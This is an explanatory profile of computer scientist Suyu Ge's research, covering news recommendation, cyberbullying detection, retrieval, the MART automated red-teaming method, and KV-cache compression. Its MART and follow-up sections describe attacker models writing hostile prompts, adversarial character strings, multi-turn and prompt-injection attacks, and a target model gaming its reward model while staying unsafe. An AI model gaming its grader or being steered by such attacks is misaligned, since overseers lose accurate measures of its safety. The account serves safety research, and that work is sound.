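# Suyu Ge: research at the University of Illinois, Microsoft, Meta and NVIDIA

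## Who is Suyu Ge, and where has she studied and worked?

Suyu Ge is a computer scientist who works on large language models (LLMs). These are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and they can answer questions and follow instructions. Ge completed a PhD at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2025, under Jiawei Han and Hao Peng, and then spent about half a year as a research scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook. Her papers since 2023 mostly concern how to make LLMs safer and how to make them more efficient to train and run. Her earlier work was on recommendation systems and on text mining, which extracts structured information, such as topics, opinions or relations, from large collections of text.

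On her homepage, Ge gives these dates for her education and her posts:

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | Tsinghua University | Bachelor's degree, electronic engineering |
| 2021–2025 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | PhD, computer science |
| May–August 2022 | Microsoft | Research intern |
| May–December 2023 | Meta | Research intern |
| January–December 2024 | NVIDIA | Research intern |
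| May–October 2025 | Meta | Research scientist |

### Tsinghua and Illinois

Ge's first degree was in electronic engineering, but she was publishing in computer science well before she finished it. The public computer science bibliography dblp lists eight journal, conference and workshop papers under her name from 2019 and 2020. Tao Qi, Chuhan Wu and Yongfeng Huang co-authored all eight, and half are about recommending news or products.

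In 2021 she moved to Illinois and joined Han's Data Mining Group. Han holds a named chair at the university's Siebel School of Computing and Data Science, lists data mining and text mining as his fields, and co-wrote the textbook *Data Mining: Concepts and Techniques*, now in its fourth edition. An old page on the Siebel School's website lists Ge as a first-year PhD student "especially interested in weakly supervised and unsupervised text mining methods". Weak supervision means training with a few hints, such as seed words, instead of many hand-labelled examples. She has since finished the degree, with a dissertation on a different subject.

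That dissertation is *Efficient LLM training and inference with contextual sparsity*, which the university dates 25 April 2025. It covers three methods, FastGen, LongGen and S2-Attention, that cut the memory or computing time an LLM needs for long texts. The university has not made the file public, but Ge and her co-authors had released a separate paper on each method by the end of 2024. Han and Peng advised Ge and co-chaired her committee, whose other members were Dilek Hakkani-Tür and Jianfeng Gao. Gao, who works at Microsoft, had already written a paper with Ge on one of the three methods. As of October 2024, dblp listed no joint paper by Ge and Hakkani-Tür.

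### Which papers belong to which employer

Ge's three internships total 24 months, roughly half of her time as a doctoral student. She interned continuously from May 2023 to December 2024, first at Meta and then at NVIDIA. Her homepage doesn't show whether she worked full-time, and it lists no team or project for any of the four industry posts, so readers have to infer what she did at each company from the papers.

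The affiliations printed under a paper's title are the strongest clue to where Ge has studied and worked, because they normally show where the authors did the work or who paid for it. Her co-authors' employers are a weaker clue, because people often collaborate across institutions. Dates are weaker still. Most of Ge's recent papers first came out as preprints, which are papers posted online before or without review by a journal or conference, and a preprint may appear months after the authors did the work.

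All the evidence links Ge's Meta internship to one paper, *MART*. In it, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used one LLM to write hostile prompts for another, so that the second could learn to answer them safely. They posted the preprint in November 2023, the seventh month of Ge's eight-month internship. The affiliation under the title is "GenAI, Meta", with Ge and Han also marked as affiliated with Illinois, and the two contact addresses are Ge's at Illinois and Yuning Mao's at Meta. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024) kept the Meta affiliation in the version published in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Meta also lists *MART* (2024) on its research site.

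FastGen came out in October 2023, a month before MART and also during Ge's internship at Meta, but it was most likely a collaboration between Illinois and Microsoft that ran alongside her work there. The paper on it, *Model Tells You What to Discard*, lists Ge and Han under Illinois and the other four, Yunan Zhang, Liyuan Liu, Minjia Zhang and Gao, under Microsoft. At least the experiments must have come after Ge's own internship at Microsoft, because they use Llama 1, an LLM that Meta released in February 2023, half a year after she had left Microsoft.

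For both papers, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 1 models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They used the same two collections of instructions and answers each time, LIMA and Open Assistant. This suggests that Ge was reusing tools from one project in the other during the same months, but it isn't evidence that she did both for the same employer, since both collections were open to everyone.

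Ge's summer 2022 internship at Microsoft is harder to match to a paper. The best candidate is *Augmenting Zero-Shot Dense Retrievers with Plug-in Mixture-of-Memories* (Ge, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), which is about retrieval, the task of finding documents relevant to a query. "Zero-shot" means that the system has had no training examples for the kind of search it must do. The preprint appeared in February 2023, six months after the internship ended, which is a plausible delay for a summer project. But Ge does not connect the two on her homepage, so the match is a guess.

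Ge was an intern at NVIDIA for all of 2024, as long as her Microsoft and Meta internships combined, but two papers she co-wrote that came out that year have no NVIDIA affiliation or co-author. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *S2-Attention*, wrote software that speeds up LLMs by having each part of the model use only some of the earlier tokens. The paper lists Ge and Peng under Illinois and the other six authors under Microsoft. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Goes a Long Way*, presented LongGen, a method for training an LLM to handle longer texts while using less memory. Its authors are Ge, Han and Peng from Illinois and Xihui Lin and Yunan Zhang from Microsoft. The LongGen paper mentions NVIDIA only as the maker of the 32 processors on which the authors trained their models.

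Web and preprint searches found no NVIDIA paper or model report that names Ge. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because her name could be in the long contributor list of a model report. Interns also often work on internal code that never becomes a paper. The internship is known only from her own homepage, and its subject is unknown.

All three papers behind the dissertation therefore have Microsoft co-authors, and none lists an affiliation with Meta or NVIDIA, where Ge was an intern when the papers came out. Her one internship at Microsoft lasted four months and ended more than a year before the earliest paper appeared. No public document shows that the collaboration began during that internship.

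### The people she worked with

In computer science, the person listed first on a paper usually did most of the work. People who contributed equally mark their names with an asterisk and count as equal first authors, whatever order they are listed in. Ge shares first authorship on all the dissertation papers, with Yunan Zhang and Liyuan Liu on FastGen and with Lin and Yunan Zhang on both LongGen and S2-Attention. She is the sole first author on only one of the four papers she selects for her homepage, MART.

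Yunan Zhang is the only person besides Ge who worked on all three dissertation methods, which makes Zhang her closest collaborator on efficiency. Lin joined for the two 2024 papers. Lin is the first author on S2-Attention and keeps the code in a personal public repository, so the system is not Ge's alone.

Han has co-authored the broadest range of her work, including all six conference papers that dblp lists for her from 2022 to 2024. These include MART, FastGen, and work on summarization, relation extraction and retrieval. He also co-authored the LongGen paper, but not S2-Attention.

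Peng, her other adviser, became involved later. He is not listed as an author on MART, FastGen or the first version of S2-Attention, which Lin, Zhang, Ge and three others posted in July 2024 as *Efficient LLM Training and Serving with Heterogeneous Context Sharding among Attention Heads*. They later revised the preprint, changing its title and adding Peng and Liliang Ren as authors. Peng's joint papers with Ge are the two on sparse attention, which restricts attention to some of the earlier tokens. Both belong to the last part of her doctorate, and Ge doesn't say when he became her adviser.

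Three others worked with her in a more limited way. Gao is the last-named author on FastGen and later sat on her dissertation committee. Mao was the Meta contact for MART and had already worked with Ge and Han on a 2022 paper about summarizing documents at different levels of detail. Chenyan Xiong wrote one paper with her, the 2023 retrieval paper.

### After the doctorate

Ge started as a research scientist at Meta in May 2025, the month after the date on her dissertation, and left in October. No first-hand account from Ge, Meta or anyone else explains why she left. As of April 2026, her homepage listed no later position.

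Ge's publication record for this period is just as sparse. The newest papers in her own selection are from 2024, so none can come from her months as a research scientist. Her dblp list was last updated on 7 October 2024, too early to include even LongGen. Web and preprint searches find no paper by her and no new position after October 2025. She may have stopped publishing, joined an employer that does not publish, or simply not updated her page.

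## What did her early research on text mining, recommendation and retrieval do?

Before she turned to LLMs, Ge mostly built smaller neural networks that each did one job, such as choosing news stories for a reader or sorting restaurant reviews. She was first author on the four papers described below, published between 2020 and 2023. In each, the system starts with too little information: a headline is vague, a single comment can't show that bullying is repeated, reviews come without labels, or a search query is only a few words long. Each method makes up for this by drawing on other data. All four turn text into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

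### Recommending news

A news site can't recommend stories from click records alone, because its stories are always new and many readers have clicked on very few. It also has to use the text, but headlines are short and often unclear. In *Graph Enhanced Representation Learning for News Recommendation* (2020), Ge, Wu and colleagues tried to make up for both the limited click records and the unclear headlines by using the clicks of similar readers. They presented the method, GERL, at that year's Web Conference, while Ge was still an undergraduate at Tsinghua.

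GERL starts from a graph that links each reader to the stories they have clicked. Two readers are neighbours if they clicked the same story, and two stories are neighbours if the same reader clicked both. In one example from the paper, a headline mentions only "The King", and a more detailed neighbouring story suggests that it is about President Trump. GERL then scores a story for a reader in four steps:

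1. It turns the headline into a vector. To do this it uses attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each word, and it adds a vector for the story's topic.
2. It describes the reader by a weighted average of the stories they have clicked, plus a vector that it learns for that reader alone.
3. It adds weighted averages of up to 15 neighbouring readers and up to 15 neighbouring stories.
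4. It takes the dot product of the reader's vector and the story's vector, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. A higher total means that the reader is more likely to click.

During training, GERL had to pick out the story that a reader had clicked from a set of five.

The experiments used a month of MSN News logs, covering about 242,000 readers and 249,000 stories, with the last week kept for testing. They measured AUC, the probability that a system ranks a clicked story above an unclicked one. GERL scored 68.55, compared with 65.88 for DKN, the best earlier system tested, and 50 for random guessing. A version of GERL without neighbours scored 67.74, so the graph accounts for less than a third of the improvement over DKN, and most of it came from the way GERL processes headlines and click histories.

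One limit was computing power, which is why the authors stopped at 15 neighbours. Scores were still rising slightly when they tried more.

### Detecting cyberbullying

Ge wrote her next first-author paper, *Improving Cyberbullying Detection with User Interaction* (2020), with Lu Cheng and Huan Liu of Arizona State University, and it appeared at the Web Conference in 2021. They classified whole sessions, meaning a post together with all the comments under it, because bullying is repeated behaviour and a system can detect repetition only by comparing comments. Most earlier systems judged each comment on its own.

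To compare comments, the TGBully system links every comment in a session to every other comment. Following who replied to whom would leave few links between users other than the owner of the post, because most comments address the owner.

TGBully first turns each comment into a vector with a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. It does the same with the commenter's earlier comments from other sessions, as a clue to how that person usually writes. Next, it gives each pair of comments a weight:

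weight = tanh(topic similarity + w × time gap)

The topic similarity is the dot product of the two comments' vectors after a learned transformation. The time gap is in minutes, w is a learned number, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. TGBully then updates each comment's vector with a weighted sum of all the comments in the session, so similar insults posted close together can reinforce each other. Finally, it combines these vectors with the commenters' histories and labels the session as bullying or not.

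Ge and her coauthors used 2,218 sessions from Instagram and 970 from Vine, a video app. Five crowdworkers had judged each session, and it counted as bullying if at least three of them said it was. Just under a third of the sessions in each set met that threshold. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of bullying sessions that a system catches with the share of the sessions it flags that are bullying. On Instagram, TGBully scored 80.97 out of 100, against 77.55 for HANCD, an earlier system by Cheng, Liu and others that also uses the timing of comments. TGBully caught 83% of the bullying sessions and HANCD caught 77%. When the researchers removed parts of TGBully one at a time, removing topic similarity lowered performance the most.

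The main limitation is the small amount of data. The Vine test set had only 97 sessions, and TGBully beat the next best system there by 1.25 points, less than the typical variation of about two points between runs. The Vine data also lacked users' earlier comments, so the researchers used profile descriptions instead. They also did not establish how well TGBully identifies the individual comments that make a session abusive. Three graduate students labelled the comments in 100 sessions, but the paper shows only two of these sessions as examples and gives no overall score.

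### FineSum and weak supervision

At Illinois, Ge took up weakly supervised text mining, the interest listed on her early Siebel School page. In weak supervision, the system uses a few hints from people to label its own training data. This saves a lot of manual labeling, but the system will mislabel some examples, so a good method also needs to filter out mistakes.

*FineSum* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to reviews, summarising what customers think of one target, such as a restaurant. Earlier systems might report that opinions of the food are good, without distinguishing people who love the burgers from people who hate the fish. Labelling reviews in that much detail would be expensive. Ge and colleagues posted a first version in 2021 as *Fine-Grained Opinion Summarization with Minimal Supervision*, where the "minimal supervision" is the names of the aspects and a few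 keywords for each. The published version uses four keywords per aspect. Those for food are "spicy", "sushi", "pizza" and "taste", and those for service are "tips", "manager", "waitress" and "servers".

FineSum turns these hints into a summary in five steps:

1. A grammar parser finds nouns together with the words that describe them, such as "slow service". It also picks up irrelevant phrases, such as "last night".
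2. FineSum learns vectors for words, sentences and aspects from the unlabelled reviews. It keeps the keywords close to their own aspect and the aspects far apart from one another.
3. It takes the 2,000 sentences closest to each aspect and treats them as labelled examples. It then fine-tunes BERT, an older language model, to recognise the aspects.
4. It compares BERT's judgement of each phrase with the judgement from the vectors. If both are confident about the same aspect, the phrase becomes a new training example. If neither finds any aspect, it becomes an example of an irrelevant phrase.
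5. It groups phrases with similar meanings. Each phrase starts as its own group, and FineSum merges groups until the phrases in them would be too far apart.

FineSum classifies opinions as positive or negative in the same way, using keywords for each. It outputs groups of short phrases from the reviews, such as one group of complaints about fish and another about the food in general.

Ge and her co-authors applied FineSum to Yelp reviews of 42 restaurants and Amazon reviews of 50 laptops. They labelled 500 restaurant phrases by hand as a test, and FineSum assigned 88.6% of them correctly, compared with 82.2% for JASen, an earlier weakly supervised system. Without the fourth step, which filters out bad examples, FineSum's accuracy fell to 76.8%, below JASen's. On whole sentences about restaurants, FineSum was again more accurate, at 87.7% against 85.0%. But JASen scored higher, by 74.9 to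 69.9, on a version of the F1 score that counts every aspect equally however rare it is, which suggests that FineSum was weaker on some of the less common aspects.

FineSum still used a small hand-labelled set to choose the confidence thresholds for the fourth step. A more important limit is that the paper tested classification and grouping separately, because no standard test of the whole task existed. The results therefore don't show whether the finished summaries would help anyone choose a restaurant.

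The authors also decided against having a model write the summaries, because such models often invented or distorted opinions. LLMs have since changed tasks like this one. In *EvioSum*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated summaries using evidence from the source texts and had both an LLM and people judge the results.

### Mixture-of-Memories and dense retrieval

A traditional search engine looks for documents that contain the words in a query. Dense retrieval compares meanings instead. A neural network turns the query and each document into vectors, and the score of a document is the dot product of the two:

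score(q, d) = **q** · **d**

The system can compute the document vectors in advance, so when a query arrives it only has to encode the query and find the closest documents. The network is difficult to train because it needs many queries paired with relevant documents, which are plentiful for web search but scarce in fields such as medicine. A network trained on web search usually does worse elsewhere.

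In Mixture-of-Memories (MoMA), Ge and colleagues tried to reduce this loss by giving the network background documents for each query. A helper retriever searches several text collections, called "memories", for ten documents that might clarify the query. The main retriever then combines the query and these documents into one vector and uses it to search the user's target collection.

Nobody had labelled which background documents are useful, so Ge and her co-authors used the main retriever's attention to choose training examples for the helper. The good examples were the five documents that received the most attention, together with documents already known to be relevant. The bad examples were other documents that the helper had ranked highly. Ge and her co-authors trained the two retrievers in turn, for three rounds.

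During training, the memories were Wikipedia, web passages from a search dataset called MS MARCO, and a database of medical terms called MeSH. For each test, Ge and her colleagues replaced the web passages with the new collection that MoMA had to search. They didn't need to retrain it, because the helper looks documents up instead of memorising them.

They tested MoMA on the 18 datasets of BEIR, a standard benchmark for search in unfamiliar fields. The score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. MoMA averaged 0.436, and the same retriever without any memory averaged 0.399. MoMA did better on 16 datasets, tied on one and did worse on one. The preprint by Ge and colleagues also compares different memories:

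| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.399 |
| MeSH only | 0.384 |
| MS MARCO only | 0.395 |
| Wikipedia only | 0.403 |
| MS MARCO, Wikipedia and MeSH | 0.411 |
| New collection only | 0.431 |
| New collection, Wikipedia and MeSH | 0.436 |

Most of the benefit came from the new collection. Adding Wikipedia and MeSH to it raised the average by only 0.005, so the experiments support the "plug-in" part of the paper's title better than the "mixture" part. In the published version the last figure is 0.453, which makes the mixture look more useful, but that score comes from a model with extra pretraining, while the other figures in the comparison are unchanged from the preprint.

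The basic version of MoMA was only slightly ahead of BM25, a decades-old method based on matching words, which averaged 0.428 on the same benchmark. The paper also left open how to choose good memories for a real application, where suitable collections may be harder to find than they were for BEIR.

According to a footnote in the preprint, the work was "partly done during Suyu's internship at Microsoft". The footnote doesn't include a year, but Ge lists only one internship there, in 2022, so it refers to that one.

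### Medical text, other text mining and bias

Several of Ge's other early papers concern medical text. She was first author of a 2019 workshop paper on finding tweets that mention adverse drug reactions, and dblp also lists her as second author of a 2021 journal article on detecting medication changes in social media posts. *FedNER* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to train a model to recognise drug names and symptoms when hospitals can't freely share patient records. Each hospital trains on its own records and sends only proposed model changes to a central server, which combines them. Because hospitals label their data differently, each keeps the top layers of its model private. At Illinois, Ge co-authored papers, though not as first author, on relation extraction (finding how the things named in a text are connected) and on summarising documents at different levels of detail.

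Ge returned to harmful language in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022), which studied whether correcting one bias in a language system affects others. Cheng and Ge contributed equally. One of the paper's two test cases was software that flags toxic comments, which can wrongly flag a harmless comment because it mentions a group such as women or Black people. The three researchers measured bias by how far the error rates for each group differed from the overall rates. In one experiment, correcting a classifier for gender bias also reduced its bias about race and religion. But they also found that reducing one bias can make another worse, and they proposed correcting several at once. Ge worked on abusive comments, and on the faults of systems that screen for them, before her 2023 research on making LLMs safer.

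## How does MART make a language model safer, and how well did it work?

Red-teaming means probing a model for unsafe behaviour so that its developers can correct it. In 2023, LLM developers still relied mainly on people for this, which was slow and expensive. More than 350 people took part in Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2-Chat, released that year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used over 100 crowdworkers to collect 42,000 hostile prompts.

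Some researchers had trained LLMs to write the hostile prompts instead. But they mostly used these attacks to find failures rather than fix them, and they attacked models that stayed the same. Nobody knew whether an automatic attacker could keep finding weaknesses in a model that was improving.

MART, short for Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming, was Ge's project during her 2023 internship at Meta. One LLM, the adversarial model, writes hostile prompts, and another, the target model, learns to answer them safely. Both learn from the results of each round, so the attacks can adapt as the target changes.

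### How a round works

Ge and colleagues started both models from the largest version of Llama 1, an LLM with 65 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns). They had first fine-tuned it on about 3,850 ordinary instructions and answers from LIMA and Open Assistant.

They also put together about 2,400 hostile prompts by hand, without answers, and sorted them by topic and style. They set aside 752 of these as a test set called SafeEval and used the rest to train the adversarial model to take one hostile prompt and write another on the same topic and in the same style.

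MART's last component was a pair of reward models, which score another model's answers. One scored safety and the other helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. Ge and colleagues wrote in the preprint that they took both from Meta's Llama 2 project, but in the published version they wrote that they trained them themselves, following that project's method.

Each round then has five steps:

1. The adversarial model receives hostile prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
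2. The target model answers the new prompts.
3. The two reward models score every answer.
4. If an answer's safety score is below a threshold, the attack has succeeded. The adversarial model trains on the successful prompt, paired with the older prompt that inspired it.
5. If an answer scores above a threshold for safety and another for helpfulness, the target model trains on that answer.

MART uses the helpfulness threshold because a model trained on answers chosen only for safety may start refusing too much. Ge and colleagues illustrate this with two answers that both scored 0.91 for safety. One, a flat refusal to write a post based on a stereotype, scored only 0.27 for helpfulness, so MART rejected it. The other responded to a question about dodging taxes by explaining that this is illegal and listing legal ways to save money. It scored 0.85 for helpfulness, so MART kept it.

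The target model therefore learns by imitating its own best answers. When the target fails on a prompt, the adversarial model learns to write similar prompts, and the target trains on the ones it answers well. MART normally doesn't show the target a better answer to the prompt it failed.

This works only if the target already gives enough good answers, and in the first round it gave too few. The researchers got more by putting an instruction before each prompt to watch for dangerous requests, a technique called context distillation. They dropped it in later rounds because it no longer helped much and could make a better model overcautious. In the last round, they had the target answer each prompt several times and kept the answers that passed both thresholds.

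MART needed few examples. Of the thresholds tested, 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness gave the best results, though only 272 answers met them. Lowering the safety threshold to 0.4 left 688 answers but did not produce a better model. However, performance varied little across the thresholds.

### How much safer the model became

The main measure was the violation rate, the share of a model's answers that a judge considers unsafe. Ge and colleagues measured it with the safety reward model and also with human annotators. They used SafeEval and 2,312 hostile prompts that Anthropic had published. The starting model in this table had the same general fine-tuning but no MART training:

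| Model | SafeEval, people | SafeEval, reward model | Anthropic prompts, people | Anthropic prompts, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.2% | 31.4% | 12.1% | 26.7% |
| After four rounds of MART | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| ChatGPT | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat (70 billion parameters) | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The abstract reports a cut of up to 84.7%, which is the fall in the rate of unsafe answers from 31.4% to 4.8% on SafeEval, as graded by a reward model. By human judgement the rate fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a cut of a little over half. The human figure is the better guide, because the same reward model was used to choose the training data. A model trained this way may learn to give whatever answers score highly, including ones that people would still call unsafe. In the preprint, Ge and colleagues gave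 this risk as their reason for adding human judges, but they left the warning out of the published version.

The SafeEval figures fit this worry but don't prove it. The reward model flagged far more of the starting model's answers than people did, and fewer of MART's. But it also flagged only about half as many of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers as people did, and OpenAI did not train those models with MART. On Anthropic's prompts, the reward model flagged more of MART's answers than people did. Much of the gap probably arose because the reward model was too harsh on the starting model and, on SafeEval, too lenient on safer ones.

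Ge and colleagues defend the reward model by saying that it ranks the systems much as people do. The five models in the table come in the same order by reward model score and by human rating on both test sets. This is good evidence that MART made the model safer and that the three commercial-scale chat models were safer still, but it doesn't show that the improvement was as large as claimed.

MART saved labour, but its model was less safe than Llama 2-Chat. By human judgement, it gave almost twice as many unsafe answers on SafeEval and three times as many on Anthropic's prompts. The second comparison may be unfair because, as Ge and colleagues pointed out in the preprint, Llama 2-Chat's training may have included Anthropic's data. MART also used more human work than its 2,400 prompts suggest, since its reward models depend on human preference data that people had to collect first.

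### Why training stopped after four rounds

The reward model's figures for each round show how the contest developed:

| Prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the adversarial model | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

More than half of the improvement on SafeEval came in the first round. In the second, the adversarial model's success rate rose slightly even though the target had become safer on both fixed test sets, so the attacks were adapting. The success rate then fell, and by the fourth round only about one in ten new prompts drew an unsafe answer, which left too little material for another round of training.

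Human judgements show that the target model still had weaknesses at that point, but the adversarial model was no longer exposing enough of them. Ge and colleagues suggested adding human red-teamers or other attack methods to make further progress.

They had already compared the adversarial model with two alternatives. The first showed an LLM some hostile prompts and asked for more, without training it on the results. This produced the fewest successful attacks and the smallest gain in safety. The second searched automatically for strings of characters that make a model more likely to comply. These attacks were the most successful in the first round but became less effective after the target's first safety training, probably because the strings look unnatural and are easy to recognise. Both results support the decision to keep training the adversarial model.

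### The cost in helpfulness

The model's helpfulness score on 480 everyday questions that annotators wrote for the project fell 3–4% from the first round to the fourth. Its score on AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 instructions, barely changed. The loss is small, especially since the researchers added no extra helpfulness data during training, whereas Meta had used about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data for Llama 2-Chat.

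However, the helpfulness scores came from a reward model that also helped choose the training data, and Ge and colleagues did not report having people check them. They also didn't test harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program, where an overly cautious model is most likely to fail. Ge had studied a similar error in her earlier work on toxic-comment filters.

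### The ethical statement

Ge and colleagues wrote in an ethical statement that MART does not remove the need for careful system design, well-chosen data, human oversight and continuous monitoring. They wanted to help developers of safe assistants and acknowledged that others could misuse such methods. Their results support the point about oversight, since only the human judges revealed how much the headline figure overstated the improvement. The statement represents the shared view of eight authors, so it is weak evidence of Ge's personal views on AI safety.

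### Later work with reinforcement learning

The main extensions Ge and colleagues left for future work were reinforcement learning and multi-turn conversations. Ge's dissertation is about efficiency and doesn't cover either. Other researchers have since worked on both.

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer it tries, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The model can learn directly from its bad answers as well as its good ones, while MART's target model only imitates good answers.

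In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single LLM play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests, and the defender loses points for refusing the harmless ones, so it can't win by refusing everything. On one set of hostile prompts, this training cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's rate of unsafe answers from 23.7% to 9.4%.

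Experiments by Liu and colleagues also support MART's idea that attacker and target should change together. When they trained an attacker against a fixed target, the attacker used the same tactic in 86% of its attacks. When both sides learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

To check that MART's headline figure didn't depend on using the same judge for training and grading, the researchers trained a model with one judge and graded it with another. They also ran tests whose judges had played no part in training. The model still became safer by these measures.

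Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a design closer to MART's in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They kept the attacker and defender as separate models but trained them at the same time with reinforcement learning. Their judge usually compares two answers and picks the better one, because LLM judges are less reliable when they score answers one at a time.

With this choice, their version of Qwen2.5, an LLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave unsafe answers 4.7% of the time on a standard set of hostile prompts, compared with 14.1% when the judge scored each answer separately. Paulus and colleagues think separate scores are easier for a model to exploit. MART's reward models also score answers separately, which is a reason to take the risk of overfitting seriously, although the training methods differ.

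They also tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. On another set of hostile prompts, the defender's rate of unsafe answers was 8.5% when the attacker learned to make better attacks and 16.6% when it did not. But some models complied with fewer harmless prompts after the training. Their version of Llama 3.1 complied with only 70% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, down from 99%. MART's tests would not have detected a problem like this.

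OpenAI has applied the same general idea on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker against many defenders at once, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an earlier experiment with only one defender, the attacker often ended up with a narrow set of attacks. MART may have the same weakness, since it also has only one target.

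GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page. In a test on scenarios unlike those in its training, its attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. MART instead dealt with hostile requests from users. GPT-Red has had less training on those and on conversations of several turns.

### Later work on conversations

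MART tests one prompt and one answer at a time, but a user can also work towards a harmful request over several messages. Safety training on single prompts may not help much against this. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on single prompts and tested it against three automated attackers. The success rates of the two single-prompt attackers fell from 30.5% to 18.5% and from 55.5% to 33.6%, but the third attacker, which holds conversations, still succeeded 80% of the time, down from 88%.

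*MTSA* (2025) describes a method much like MART for dialogue. The method updates an attacking model and a target model in turn, using whole conversations between them. Early on, when the target is still unsafe, the method uses a safety prompt to revise harmful replies, much as MART did in its first round. It rewards the attacker for variety as well as success.

In *FERRET*, Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied only how to attack a model. FERRET finds promising opening messages and develops them into conversations that can include images. Its attacks on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model succeeded 21.7% of the time with three turns and 13.7% with one. Mehrabi and colleagues did not use the attacks to retrain the model, whereas MART was designed to fix the failures it found.

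Automatic and human judges still disagree about how often attacks succeed. An automatic judge put the success rate of three-turn attacks at 21.7%, while human experts who reviewed 1,000 of those conversations put it at 27.4%. For a sample of single-turn attacks, the experts found a 6% success rate, less than half the automatic judge's rate for all single-turn attacks.

These papers give little idea of how MART would perform against newer methods. Mehrabi and colleagues mention it as an example of automatic red-teaming but compare FERRET with two other systems. Wallace and colleagues cite it once, among earlier methods with narrower goals, and don't include it in their main experiments. They name other work as closer to their own, including a paper on multi-round red-teaming that came out a month before MART. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Paulus and colleagues cite MART.

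## How did her dissertation make language models cheaper to train and run?

Ge's dissertation is about the memory and computation that LLMs need for long texts. An LLM answering questions about a book has to keep information about every token in memory, and it rereads that information for each token it writes. FastGen, LongGen and S2-Attention reduce these requirements by letting parts of the model use only some of the earlier tokens. FastGen applies this to a model that is already trained, while LongGen and S2-Attention train the model to work that way.

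### Attention and the KV cache

Each layer of an LLM contains attention heads, which decide how much each earlier token counts when the model computes the next one. A head turns every token into three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query, **q**, with the key, **k**, of each token so far, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(**q** · **k**ᵢ) ÷ the sum of exp(**q** · **k**ⱼ) over all tokens so far

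The head's output is the average of the value vectors under these weights. (Real models also divide each dot product by a constant.)

The keys and values of old tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama models, each token takes up:

2 vectors × 32 layers × 32 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 MB

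A text of 128K tokens (131,072) therefore needs about 69 GB. The model's parameters need only 14 GB, as Ge and colleagues note in the LongGen paper, but together they exceed the memory of a single H100, one of the NVIDIA processors (GPUs) that run most LLMs.

Long texts also take more time to process. To read a prompt, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the attention computation. Then, for every token the model writes, the GPU has to read the whole cache. Sparse attention can reduce both the computation and the cache reading, provided each head keeps the tokens it needs.

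### FastGen

Ge and colleagues posted the FastGen paper on 3 October 2023. They had found that attention heads in the same model distribute their attention very differently. In the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1, most heads in the middle layers put over 95% of their attention weight on special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text. More of the heads in the first and last layers spread their weight widely. A standard cache stores every token for both kinds of head.

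FastGen instead chooses one of five rules for each head:

- keep only the special tokens
- keep special tokens and punctuation
- keep these and the tokens that have received the most attention so far
- keep all of these and the most recent tokens
- keep everything

The method chooses a rule for each attention head while the model processes the prompt. It calculates how closely the attention weights from each rule's reduced cache would match the original ones. Among the rules that recover a set share of the attention, such as 95%, it picks the one that needs the least memory. The head uses that rule for the rest of the answer, and the model needs no further training. Choosing the rules took 0.11 seconds on the 65-billion-parameter model, at most 0.35% of the time for a whole answer.

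This works only if a head's attention pattern stays much the same from the prompt to the answer. Ge and colleagues checked several heads up to the 30th token of an answer and found that the patterns stayed fairly stable. Thirty tokens is short compared with some of their speed tests, which ran to 16,384.

To measure quality, they had GPT-4 compare answers written with FastGen and answers written with the full cache, on the AlpacaEval instructions. A win rate of 50% would mean no loss. The memory figures are for sequences of 512 tokens:

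| Llama 1 model | Attention recovered, at least | Cache removed | Win rate against full cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 98% | 16.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 91% | 56.6% | 30.8% |
| 65 billion parameters | 98% | 36.0% | 49.8% |
| 65 billion parameters | 95% | 44.9% | 44.2% |
| 65 billion parameters | 93% | 56.3% | 40.9% |

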